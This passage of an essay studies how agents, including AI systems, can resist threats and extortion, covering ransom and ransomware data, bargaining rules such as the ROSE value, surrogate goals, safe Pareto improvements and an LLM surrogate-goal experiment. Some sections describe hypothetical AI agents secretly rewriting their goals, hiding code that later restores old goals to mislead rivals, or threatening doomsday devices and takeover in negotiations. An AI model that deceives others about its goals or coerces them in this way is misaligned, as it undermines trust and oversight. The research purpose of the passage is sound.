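Bob could also give in sometimes, but not often enough to make threatening him worthwhile. Yudkowsky has described this approach for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair but is offered only $4. She can accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then makes slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better by offering $5. If he offered her $1, she would accept with probability slightly below 5/9.

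The same method works for threats. If Alice is certain to press the button after a refusal, her threat pays only if Bob gives in more than a third of the time. For any demand D and cost C of carrying out the threat, the threshold is C / (D + C). If Bob gives in 33 percent of the time, Alice loses $5 on average by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

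| Cost to Alice of pressing the button | Bob's chance of giving in must be below | Bob's average loss if she threatens him anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4.8% | about $9,570 |
| $500 | 33.3% | about $7,000 |
| $5,000 | 83.3% | about $2,500 |

The method helps most when carrying out the threat would greatly harm the threatener, as in Chicken. Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash, and when only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would then give each driver an average of 2. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, which is worse than the coin toss, and the drivers crash only 3 percent of the time.

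Moral threats may take far fewer resources to carry out. A threatener who demands 30 percent of the world's resources, and would use 1 percent to carry out the threat, needs only a 3.2 percent chance of success to break even. To deter the threat, the target would have to refuse about 97 percent of the time, which is hardly different from never giving in.

Bob also needs to know how much Alice would lose by carrying out the threat, and if he doesn't know, the safest version of the policy is to refuse. He has to choose at random in a way that she can check, and he can't draw again if he dislikes the result. If pressing the button would benefit Alice, through her reputation or because she is spiteful, she will not be deterred even if Bob is certain to refuse. Honest disagreements about what is fair also lead to refusals, and in complicated disputes these might waste almost as much as a policy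 of never giving in.

### Do ransoms encourage kidnapping?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. They estimate that concessions to terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26 to 57 percent.

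Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, finds little evidence that refusal protects a country's own citizens. Between 1970 and 2016 terrorists kidnapped 356 Americans and 149 Britons, but only 143 French people and 108 Germans, although France and Germany reportedly pay ransoms. These totals are not adjusted for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places. Still, kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach. If they don't check nationality first, one country's refusal makes kidnapping slightly less profitable overall but does little to protect its own citizens.

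The countries' behavior also differs less than their official policies suggest. According to figures from Brandt and colleagues that Jenkins quotes, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 percent of cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8 percent of cases involving citizens of countries thought to pay.

Refusal appears to make kidnappings deadlier. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton, which found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries. At the top of Brandt and colleagues' range, paying ransoms leads to 187 kidnappings for every 100 under a policy of refusal. If the American death rate applied under refusal and the other rate under payment, about 22 of the 187 hostages would die, compared with 47 of the 100. Refusal would then save hostages' lives only if it kept the death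 rate below about 22 percent.

This calculation probably makes refusing to pay look worse than it is. Jenkins thinks jihadists' hatred of the United States explains part of the difference in death rates, and ransoms also pay for weapons that kill other people. But the calculation shows that a policy can substantially reduce kidnappings and still lead to more hostage deaths.

Refusal can also redirect kidnappers to other targets. When the Argentine government took a hard line in the 1970s, urban guerrillas turned to corporations, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins concludes that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions.

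### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 72.2 percent in 2023, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

Attacks have not fallen in response. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that attacks claimed by gangs rose 50 percent in 2025. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as gangs went after larger victims. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for the year and expected the total to reach $900 million, roughly the same as in 2024.

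Attacks are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if nearly every victim refuses to pay. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. At the 2025 median payment, a gang could recover that $439 even if fewer than one victim in a hundred paid, though it has other expenses. Gangs also cannot easily tell in advance which companies will refuse, so a company that refuses mostly protects others.

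Many victims may refuse to pay because paying gets them so little. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says that only 15 percent of the company's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. The figure was 19 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*.

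Victims who need something back are more willing to pay. A survey by Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of organisations whose data was encrypted in an attack paid the ransom, close to the average for the previous four years. Among state and local government bodies, 72 percent paid.

A legal ban could make refusal more credible, because an official who is not allowed to pay is less able to give in. On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) gives the standard reason, that criminals will not attack if they cannot make money from it. Private companies outside critical infrastructure will still be allowed to pay, and *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin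 2026) explains that the government has dropped a plan to make victims get a licence first. Gangs may therefore turn to these companies, as the Argentine guerrillas turned to corporations. They might also attack a few hospitals to test whether the government will keep to the ban.

North Carolina and Florida already ban public bodies from paying ransomware demands. According to StateScoop, North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, while Florida's leaves out schools. Government Technology reports that Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force, said separate state bans were unlikely to have much effect. The task force could not agree on whether to recommend banning payments.

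### Extortion in repeated games

People often resist extortion without any formal policy. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014) describes an experiment in which Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students play 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against computer programs, without telling them what they were playing against. Half the students faced extortionate programs, which usually returned cooperation but cheated slightly more often than their partner. A student would earn the most against these programs by always cooperating, but the program would then earn even more than the student. The other half faced generous programs, which were not designed to earn more than their partner.

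The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs. They made 19.2 to 20.8 euro cents a round, compared with 23.5 to 23.7 for the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7 percent against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated.

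A student who resisted the most extortionate program by cooperating 10 percent less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Resistance gained the students nothing, because the programs could not learn from it.

Human extorters do not always learn from resistance either. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes a version of the game with a €10 bonus for outdoing one's partner. Extortionate players earned less than generous ones in the game itself, but the bonus more than made up the difference. They did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. A reputation for ruthlessness could have the same effect as the bonus.

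In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021), D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found that extortion worked only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse.

Victims also seem to resist less when the extorter has more power. In one version of the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, powerful players who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extorted partners cooperated at least as often as the partners of fairer players, but earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

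## Can an agent be built to disregard harm done only as leverage?

Someone who refuses to give in to threats has to hold firm while the threatener does something terrible. A more ambitious proposal is to build an agent that threats cannot influence. When bargaining, it would give no weight to harm that others would do only because it can respond.

Suppose Bob is such an agent, and two farmers ask him for money to treat their cattle better. One keeps her cattle in cramped sheds because it saves her $300 a year. She would do this even if Bob did not exist, so he counts the harm in full and might pay her $400 to stop. The other is Alice, who would be cruel to her cattle only because Bob minds. He counts that harm as zero and offers her nothing. If the design works, Bob can keep making moral trades, and nobody gains by threatening him.

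The design would also protect him from absurd threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, describes an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to wipe out paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the system hands over a few resources. If the system thinks there is even a one in a trillion chance that the claim is true, it may do better to comply.

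### Changing values or changing how to bargain

One way to build such an agent is to change its values, so that Bob no longer minds harm done as leverage. He would then not be tempted to give in, and Alice might find it easier to check his goals than how he would behave in every possible negotiation.

The objection to this is moral. Cattle suffer just as much when Alice mistreats them to put pressure on Bob as when she does it to save on feed. If she misjudged him and carried out her threat, a Bob with altered values would see nothing wrong, and he would not spend $50 to rescue the herd or support a law against what she did. Anyone who cares about animals for their own sake should be horrified to become like this, because it means abandoning some victims over their tormentor's motive. The objection is weaker if the target is the only victim, since a man who stopped caring about threats to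 his own reputation would wrong nobody else.

The alternative is to leave Bob's values alone and change only how he bargains. He would still rescue the herd and support the law, but he would never pay Alice to stop. In discussing how to divert threats, DiGiovanni similarly notes that an agent can change how readily it gives in to a particular kind of threat without broadly changing its preferences.

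This version avoids the moral objection, but Bob still cares about the cattle, so he has to bind himself to his policy and make sure Alice knows, as with any policy of refusal. Until he can do this, he might make himself hard to reach. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that an agent might temporarily close the channels through which it would learn of a rival's commitments. The rival then has less reason to make an aggressive commitment, because the commitment would not influence the agent. This is risky because the rival might close its own channels for the same reason.

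Both versions also need a test for whether harm is done only as leverage. Mistakes would be worse in the first version, because if Bob wrongly classified some harm as leverage, he would stop caring about it altogether. In the second, he would only miss a chance to prevent it by paying.

### If refusal were certain

The most direct test is to ask what the threatener would do if she were certain the target would refuse. Alice would leave the cattle alone, so her threat is leverage. Paying the farmer with the cramped sheds to stop is trade, because she would keep using them if refused.

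Legal punishment is a problem for this test. Suppose a state imprisons burglars purely to deter burglary. If it knew that nothing would deter burglars, it would have no reason to imprison them. By this test its threat of prison is leverage, and an agent built to disregard leverage would ignore it. If the state instead imprisoned burglars because it thought they deserved to suffer, it would do so even if nobody was ever deterred, so the agent would heed its threat. It seems perverse to heed a vengeful state and ignore one that punishes only when punishment is useful.

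Strikes fail the test too, because strikers lose their wages and most would go back to work or find another job if they were certain their employer would never give in. An AI system that ran a company and disregarded leverage would therefore ignore every strike, however reasonable the demands. If the workers did not realise this, both sides could lose a great deal before the strike collapsed.

Mixed motives create a different difficulty, because a small change in Alice's profits can greatly change what Bob would pay. Suppose cruel methods would save Alice $450 a year in feed but lose her $500 in sales. Without Bob she would not use them, so he counts the harm as leverage and offers nothing. If higher feed prices raise the saving to $550, she would use them anyway, so he counts the harm in full and might pay her thousands of dollars not to use them. Alice therefore has good reason to look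 for a benefit unrelated to Bob worth slightly more than $50 a year, or to invent one.

A single proposal can also combine a threat with an offer. *Coercive Offers* discusses the philosopher Steiner's 1975 account of the "throffer", which makes complying better and refusing worse than if there had been no proposal. If Alice says she will give Bob $100 for his old car and press her button if he keeps it, he can easily consider the $100 and disregard the button because the two are separate. Disregarding the threat is harder if a large customer proposes a new contract and hints that refusal would damage the whole relationship.

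### If the target could have committed first

By another test, a proposal counts as extortion if the target would have done better by committing in advance to refuse it and making sure the other side knew. Bob wishes he had done this with Alice. Victoria doesn't wish she had done it with Paul, because he would have gone on eating meat if he had known she would refuse every deal.

Ordinary haggling fails this test if the test is taken literally. If a buyer values something at $13 and the seller at $5, they might settle on $9, but the buyer would have done better by committing to refuse any price above $5.01. The test therefore has to be whether the target would rather be known to refuse every deal with the other party. The buyer would not, because he would lose the $4 he gains by paying $9.

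Even this version of the test wrongly counts some acts as extortion. Suppose the police tell a kidnapper that they will shoot him if he kills his hostage. He would have been better off if they had known in advance that no threat could move him, so their warning counts as extortion. So does a woman's threat to kick and scream if someone grabs her purse, since a thief would like to be known as someone who ignores kicking and screaming. Or suppose one of two flatmates has always done all the housework, and announces that she will stop unless the other does half. This counts as extortion too, because he would have done better if he had convinced her long ago that he would never do any housework.

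A test that relies on rights needs a moral baseline, and Alice and Bob disagree about that baseline, even though most people would say that the kidnapper, the thief and the lazy flatmate have no right to what they want.

*extortion and trade negotiations* tries to define extortion by ranking the possible outcomes. The extorter must like the victim's surrender best. The victim must prefer the default, where nobody makes a threat, both to surrendering and to suffering the harm. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than backing down or never making the threat. The essay admits that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would meet these conditions, depending on what one takes as the default.

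People often disagree about the default. In 1962 the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. When a company in a declining industry wants to cut pay, the union may regard decent pay as the default, and the managers may regard staying profitable as the default. Negotiators also try to shift the default, for example by saying that they personally want peace but cannot be sure of controlling their army once it arrives.

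Some philosophers look at the coercer instead of comparing the target's options with a baseline. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, these accounts consider a gunman's power, the damage he can do and his incentive to carry out his threats. An artificial agent could use some of this evidence. For example, it is easier to establish that Alice has paid for a button that is useless except for ruining Bob than to establish her motives. Her purchase distinguishes her from strikers who simply stay at home, but not from a state that builds prisons.

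### Threateners who change what they want

Alice can also get around the test of certain refusal by changing her own preferences. If she makes herself want to hurt Bob's cattle whenever he refuses her, she will hurt them even if she is certain he will refuse, and the harm will look sincere.

Miller and colleagues think that advanced AI systems may have good reason to change their own goals. They imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has rewritten its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, because its rival can see that it is not bluffing. If both agents do this, they will get nothing. An agent gains by changing its goals in this way only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe the change. It would do even better if they wrongly believed that it had changed, so it might hide a program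 that later restores its old goals. Its rivals would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake.

Bob could extend his test by asking whether Alice would have these preferences if he had never been able to respond. This would detect a deliberate change, provided he knows her history. It is less clear what he should do if nobody planned the change. *extortion and trade negotiations* describes photographers who sell compromising pictures back to the couples in them. Perhaps none of them goes looking for affairs, but those who happen to work where couples meet in secret make a profit, and the rest leave the trade. Those who remain could honestly deny any intention to blackmail anyone. So could an AI system that had become vengeful through training.

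Identifying where a preference came from does not remove it. Once Alice really wants to hurt the cattle, refusing to pay her means they suffer, but paying her encourages other people to acquire the same desire.

Changing its own goals can also be dangerous for an agent. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each rewriting its goals to value both things equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both accept, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser has now agreed to two changes that together leave it opposed to paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made its first change conditional on never accepting another that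 was bad by its original goals. The same precaution would make sense for Bob if he altered his values to resist extortion. If many AI systems had to compete to survive, Miller and colleagues expect that nearly all of their original goals would be replaced by whatever goals best influenced their rivals.

### Fallbacks that each side would choose anyway

Bargaining rules can disregard leverage without examining anyone's motives. One such rule is Diffractor's alternative to the coco value, in which the fallback is an equilibrium that each side would choose in its own interest. Pressing her button would cost Alice $500, so she doesn't press it in the fallback, and Bob pays nothing instead of the $4,750 he would pay under the coco value.

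This depends on pressing being bad for Alice. If she were indifferent, pressing and not pressing would both be equilibria, and the rule would allow any payment from zero to $5,000. If she gained even $1 by pressing, her fallback would be to press, and Bob would pay her about $5,000. One reader of Diffractor's essay worried that the rule would give agents an extra reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Here, Alice could earn about $5,000 by changing her preferences so that she gained $1 from pressing.

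Other games have several equilibria even when nobody is indifferent. In Chicken, the first driver goes straight and the second swerves in one equilibrium, and they swap roles in another. Each driver wants the fallback to be the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so they have to bargain over the fallback before they can bargain over anything else.

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can follow a shared random signal and nobody wants to ignore it if everyone else is obeying it. Drivers follow a traffic light in this way. A coin toss could likewise decide which driver swerves. But a coin weighted nine to one in favour of one driver would also give a correlated equilibrium, and Diffractor knows of no principled way to choose between the coins. With more than two parties, the rule also has to specify what a group could achieve by itself, which depends on whether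 everyone else is united or divided.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor proposed another rule in 2022, called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. Choose at random who moves first.
2. The first mover picks an action, expecting the other to respond with whatever is best for itself. The first mover may pay the other just enough to respond in a way that produces a larger joint total, and keeps the rest of the gain.
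3. The second mover then proposes the pair of actions with the largest joint total of all. It promises the first mover as much as before and keeps everything else.
4. Each party's ROSE value is its average over the two orders.

Pressing the button doesn't help Alice when she moves first. It reduces what Bob can contribute to the joint total and what she has to pay him for his cooperation by the same amount, and it costs her $500. She and Bob end up with $10,000 each, whoever moves first.

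The table gives Bob's payment to Alice under each of the three rules, depending on what she would gain or lose by pressing.

| Effect on Alice of pressing | Coco value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses $500 | $4,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Gains $1 | About $5,000 | About $5,000 | $1 |
| Gains $100 | $5,050 | $5,050 | $100 |
| Gains $9,000 | $9,500 | $9,500 | $9,000 |

Under the ROSE value, Bob compensates Alice for what she gives up by not pressing the button, however much pressing it would harm him. His payment doesn't jump suddenly as her preferences change, so it hardly matters if he slightly misjudges her motives. But she can still profit by changing her preferences if the change is big enough. If she came to want to press the button as much as she wants $9,000, Bob would pay her $9,000.

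Diffractor proved that ROSE values stay the same if every player receives free buttons, of any strength, for destroying other players' payoffs. When only one of two players can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is also the only division that meets five fairly natural conditions. One is that nobody gets less than they could guarantee themselves, and another is that adding these buttons makes no difference. Diffractor has no equally convincing proof for the general case.

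### Conditional threats and other limits

Alice's button would ruin Bob whatever he did, but the ROSE value is less effective against threats that punish only some of his choices. Suppose Bob can plant his field with wheat, which is worth $100 to him and nothing to Alice, or with clover, which is worth $50 to him and $40 to Alice, who keeps bees. Without threats, he plants wheat and owes her nothing.

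Now suppose Alice gets a device that kills wheat but not clover and costs nothing to use. If she moves first and switches it on, Bob's best response is to plant clover, which gives her $40. He does better still by paying her $40 to switch it off so that he can plant wheat. If he moves first, she gets nothing. Her ROSE value is therefore $20.

She would get the same $20 if planting wheat also set off an explosion that destroyed Bob's house, because her payment depends on what she could gain from the threat, not on how much it would hurt him. This removes much of the incentive to invent worse harms, but some extortion still benefits the extorter. Diffractor expects that if both sides became very good at conditional threats, the result would be much like tossing a coin to decide who gets everything they want.

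The obvious remedy, having Bob disregard anything Alice does to make wheat less attractive than clover, would also make him disregard ordinary trades, such as an offer of $60 if he plants clover. Diffractor could not find a clean way to separate threats from such trades, but later reported a different rule that provably avoids the problem, though it still needs a lot of work.

When the parties cannot pay each other freely, several outcomes may satisfy the ROSE conditions. Diffractor suggests that they use the same rule again to bargain over which outcome to choose, and expects each round to leave less in dispute. One reader objected that a stubborn player could still threaten to wreck everything over the small amount that remained.

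The ROSE value can also underpay sellers. If a baker has already made a loaf and will otherwise throw it away, he gives up nothing by handing it over, so the rule gives him almost nothing for it. He could agree on a price before he bakes, but that would only cover his costs. A rule that removes the advantage of threatening harm may therefore also remove the advantage of being able to withhold goods, which honest sellers rely on to make a living.

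### Getting both sides to use the rule

These rules work best when everyone accepts them, and Alice has no reason to accept one that cuts her payment from $4,750 to zero. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining does not assume that agents will agree on any bargaining rule or settle into an equilibrium. It treats a change of values as one more commitment an agent might make before negotiating.

Researchers have since looked for guarantees that agents would accept even if they disagree about what is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) note that Diffractor's rule starts from a fallback called the Pareto meet minimum. This gives each party the least it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse.

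In their example, two AI assistants must choose a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing. They can secure the minimum of 1 each by agreeing to use the third slot if they fail to agree on either of the others. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, agents who can read each other's programs will always be willing to guarantee each other at least this much. They cannot count on more, because each may hold out for its favourite slot. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged in a research agenda that the published procedure needs reworking, because it offers the minimum unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

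This guarantee limits the damage when bargaining fails, but it does not remove Alice's leverage. It leaves Bob no worse off than if he had given in completely, which protects him very little if she demands everything he owns. If she rejects any rule that would leave him with more, he can still apply one on his own and refuse to give her more than it allows. She may then carry out her threat, which is the risk anyone takes by refusing one.

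## Can threats be redirected to a harmless target?

No matter how Bob refuses Alice, she may carry out her threat. To limit the harm, Bob could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose frustration hurts nobody, and defend it as strongly as the goals he really cares about. Alice could then get just as much out of him by threatening the surrogate goal, and if he refused, carrying out the threat would cause no suffering.

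Caspar Oesterheld proposed redirecting threats to a harmless target in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann published the first account of the idea a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive. It changes its goals so that it also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter who would have threatened to kill it can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Baumann suggests that the anger some people feel when others burn flags or holy books may work a little like this, though presumably nobody developed that reaction on purpose.

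### What Bob saves and what he still loses

Suppose Alice demands resources worth 40 from Bob and threatens to mistreat animals, which he would count as a loss of 100. She would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, and she has bound herself to do so if he refuses. She doesn't know how stubborn he is, but there is a 60 percent chance that he will give in.

Suppose Bob minds Alice burning 10 units of her own money as much as he minds what she would do to the animals. She can threaten to burn the money instead, and he is just as likely to give in.

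| | Chance | Bob's loss if she threatens the animals | Bob's loss if she threatens to burn money | Alice's gain from either threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gives in | 60% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bob refuses | 40% | 100 | 0 | −10 |
| Average | | 64 | 24 | 20 |

These losses are measured by Bob's original standards, on which burnt money does not matter. His average loss falls by 40, entirely because he loses less when he refuses. The saving grows with the harm Alice can threaten. If Bob counted the mistreatment as a loss of 1,000 and was still 60 percent likely to give in, his average loss would fall from 424 to 24. Surrogate goals are therefore most valuable to suffering-focused agents and others with a high badness ratio.

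But Bob still loses 24 on average by giving in, and Alice can use what she gets from him to make more threats. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals do nothing about this and suggests combining them with other defences.

Alice has no reason to object to a surrogate goal, because she expects to gain 20 with or without it. A policy of never giving in would deprive her of that gain, and Baumann warns that extorters might punish people for adopting such policies. They would target what their victims originally cared about, because harming that would deter other potential victims from adopting the same policy. Baumann therefore thinks it may be wise to adopt a surrogate goal before any defence that extorters would resent.

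Bob also cares about the cattle as much as before, so he avoids the moral objection to an agent that stops caring about cruelty when someone uses it as leverage.

### Choosing the target

A good surrogate goal should not distract an agent from its other goals. Platinum spheres of exactly the right size almost never occur, so an agent that dreads them can normally ignore them. An agent could also object only to spheres that someone makes as a threat, but then it would have to recognise threats, which raises the difficulties of distinguishing extortion from trade.

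The surrogate must also be separate from the original goal. An agent that feared death and chose "prevent murder" as its surrogate would gain nothing, because a death threat would target both goals. Even with separate goals, an extorter who wanted a bigger threat might threaten to kill the agent as well as create the sphere. Baumann suggests having the agent regard larger spheres as worse, so that the extorter can make a bigger threat by threatening to create a larger sphere.

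Surrogate goals can also fail when people share values. If several relatives all want a woman to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal, an extorter may prefer to threaten her life because that puts pressure on the whole family at once. Moral threats raise the same problem on a larger scale. If thousands of people care about cattle and only Bob minds burning money, Alice may do better to threaten the cattle and demand payment from everyone who cares about them. Baumann suggests that people with similar goals should choose similar surrogates, but does not know how they would coordinate. Each person might also prefer an unusual surrogate that few extorters would think of threatening.

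Eliezer Yudkowsky independently thought of a similar device. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an AI system with human values also treats a particular string of characters, written on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could exist. Extorters would then threaten to write the string. The device would also protect against some accidents, such as a hardware error that reversed the system's goals. The system would then fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string instead of whatever people most dread.

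Yudkowsky rejected the idea because nobody would write the string if the system's goals did not mention it, so the system would have a reason to leave this goal out of any successor it built. One possible repair is to choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, and give it so little weight that the system would make only a small effort to prevent it. Yudkowsky preferred to keep full descriptions of human values, and especially of fates worse than death, out of early AI systems.

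Baumann agrees that an agent might want to drop its surrogate goal or replace it with another, but thinks it could commit not to, perhaps by valuing its new goals for their own sake. An agent that follows updateless decision theory would not need to change its goals. It would take threats against the sphere seriously because that is the best policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party at least as well off whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. If p stands for those strategies and f(p) for the strategies after the change, then for every party and every possible p,

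payoff under f(p) ≥ payoff under p

The parties can keep making the same demands as before, without having to predict how their negotiations will go or agree on what would be fair.

Simulated conflict is another example. The parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Fearon's two states, which each had an even chance of winning $100 in a war that would cost them $20 each, could toss a coin for the money. Each would then expect $50 instead of $30. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, which armies sometimes used to settle battles, as a possible precedent.

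The substitute can itself be a conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause that applies only if the other has a matching one. Under these clauses, if their demands clash, both will try to take over but neither will use the device, so much less is at stake.

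The parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt. One state might accept only a lottery that matches its chances of winning a war, while the other insists on a fair coin. This disagreement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer called the selection problem, could recreate the conflict the parties were trying to avoid.

### Which improvements would agents accept?

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem with programs that renegotiate. Each party submits a program that can read the other's code, and the programs work as follows:

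1. They work out what would happen if both followed their ordinary strategies.
2. If the result would be wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept. Its list can depend on what the other program is like.
3. If the lists overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap that they cannot improve for one party without hurting the other. Otherwise they follow their ordinary strategies.

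Under certain assumptions, programs like these provide the minimum guarantee described earlier. For the two AI assistants choosing a meeting time, that was the slot worth 1 to each. An assistant loses nothing by listing that slot as a fallback if they would otherwise not meet, because this gives the other assistant no reason to stop accepting the first assistant's favorite slot. If the first assistant also offered a more generous compromise, the other might hold out for that.

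Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that programs of this kind will therefore avoid annihilation when two sides threaten to destroy each other, as long as both would rather give in completely than be annihilated.

The result relies on strong assumptions. The parties must be able to read each other's programs perfectly, know how much each party values each outcome, and choose their programs independently. Each must also believe that the other will not bargain harder just because it faces a program that can renegotiate. Macé and colleagues consider this belief reasonable, because the other party has nothing to gain by doing so.

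DiGiovanni has since raised a possible exception. An agent that fears exploitation might judge its rivals by crude signs, such as whether they use these programs at all, and demand more from those that do. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not require independent choices, but DiGiovanni says this needs more careful checking.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Altering an AI system's goals helps only if others can verify the change, and nobody can inspect the minds of a president and cabinet to check their goals. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for safe Pareto improvements that use only promises whose violation would be visible in the parties' actions.

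In one example, melting ice opens a sea passage that two countries both claim. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. If only one sends its navy, it wins the disputed waters, and if both do, they fight. Before choosing, they could agree to play a "token game", in which each secretly writes down "announce" or "navy" and they reveal their choices together. They would also promise to act on the result according to a fixed table of lotteries.

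| What the countries choose | Payoffs by default | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One announces, the other sends its navy | 0 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. If people choose the same way in games with the same structure, the countries will write down whatever they would otherwise have done, and neither can end up with a lower average payoff. The improvement is possible because controlling more of the passage brings increasing returns. The two countries' payoffs add up to 7 when one wins the whole passage, but only 5 when one wins just the disputed waters and 4 when they share those waters, so both can gain from lotteries for the whole passage.

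If both write "navy", however, they toss a coin to decide whether to announce their claims or go to war, so the token game only halves the chance of war in that case.

A party can also promise not to use a particular option. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine a lawyer negotiating a contract with a non-lawyer. The lawyer would normally add loopholes, so the other party insists on a simple contract that is worse for both. If the lawyer publicly promises not to use loopholes, they can agree on a more flexible contract, which in the example raises both parties' payoffs by 1, whatever terms they demand.

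Token games may not help much with extortion. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, for two players, no such game exists if ordinary play could already lead to two different outcomes that no lottery could improve on for both. Nothing is wasted if Bob pays Alice, since she gains what he loses, or if she leaves him alone. If both outcomes were possible by default, a token game could not make her executed threats milder without making one of those outcomes worse for Alice or Bob.

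The parties would have more options if they could all prove what they would otherwise have done. They could then agree to replace only the outcomes that hurt them all. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, with such proof, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever ordinary play might be wasteful. This proof is hard to provide, but someone known to have always planned to copy a public figure's choice could provide it.

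### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld and colleagues report what they believe is the first experiment with surrogate goals. They wanted a language model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat of real harm.

They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced listing in its directory or it will spend money on spreading rumours about him. In another version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it would give in, and compared four methods:

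- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning gave the model extra training on threats to burn money, paired with responses suited to the matching real threats.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the matching real threat and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model with extra training in translation.

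Because the prompts are separate, the model doesn't see the original threat when it chooses a response. If it saw that the threat was only to burn money, it might be less likely to give in.

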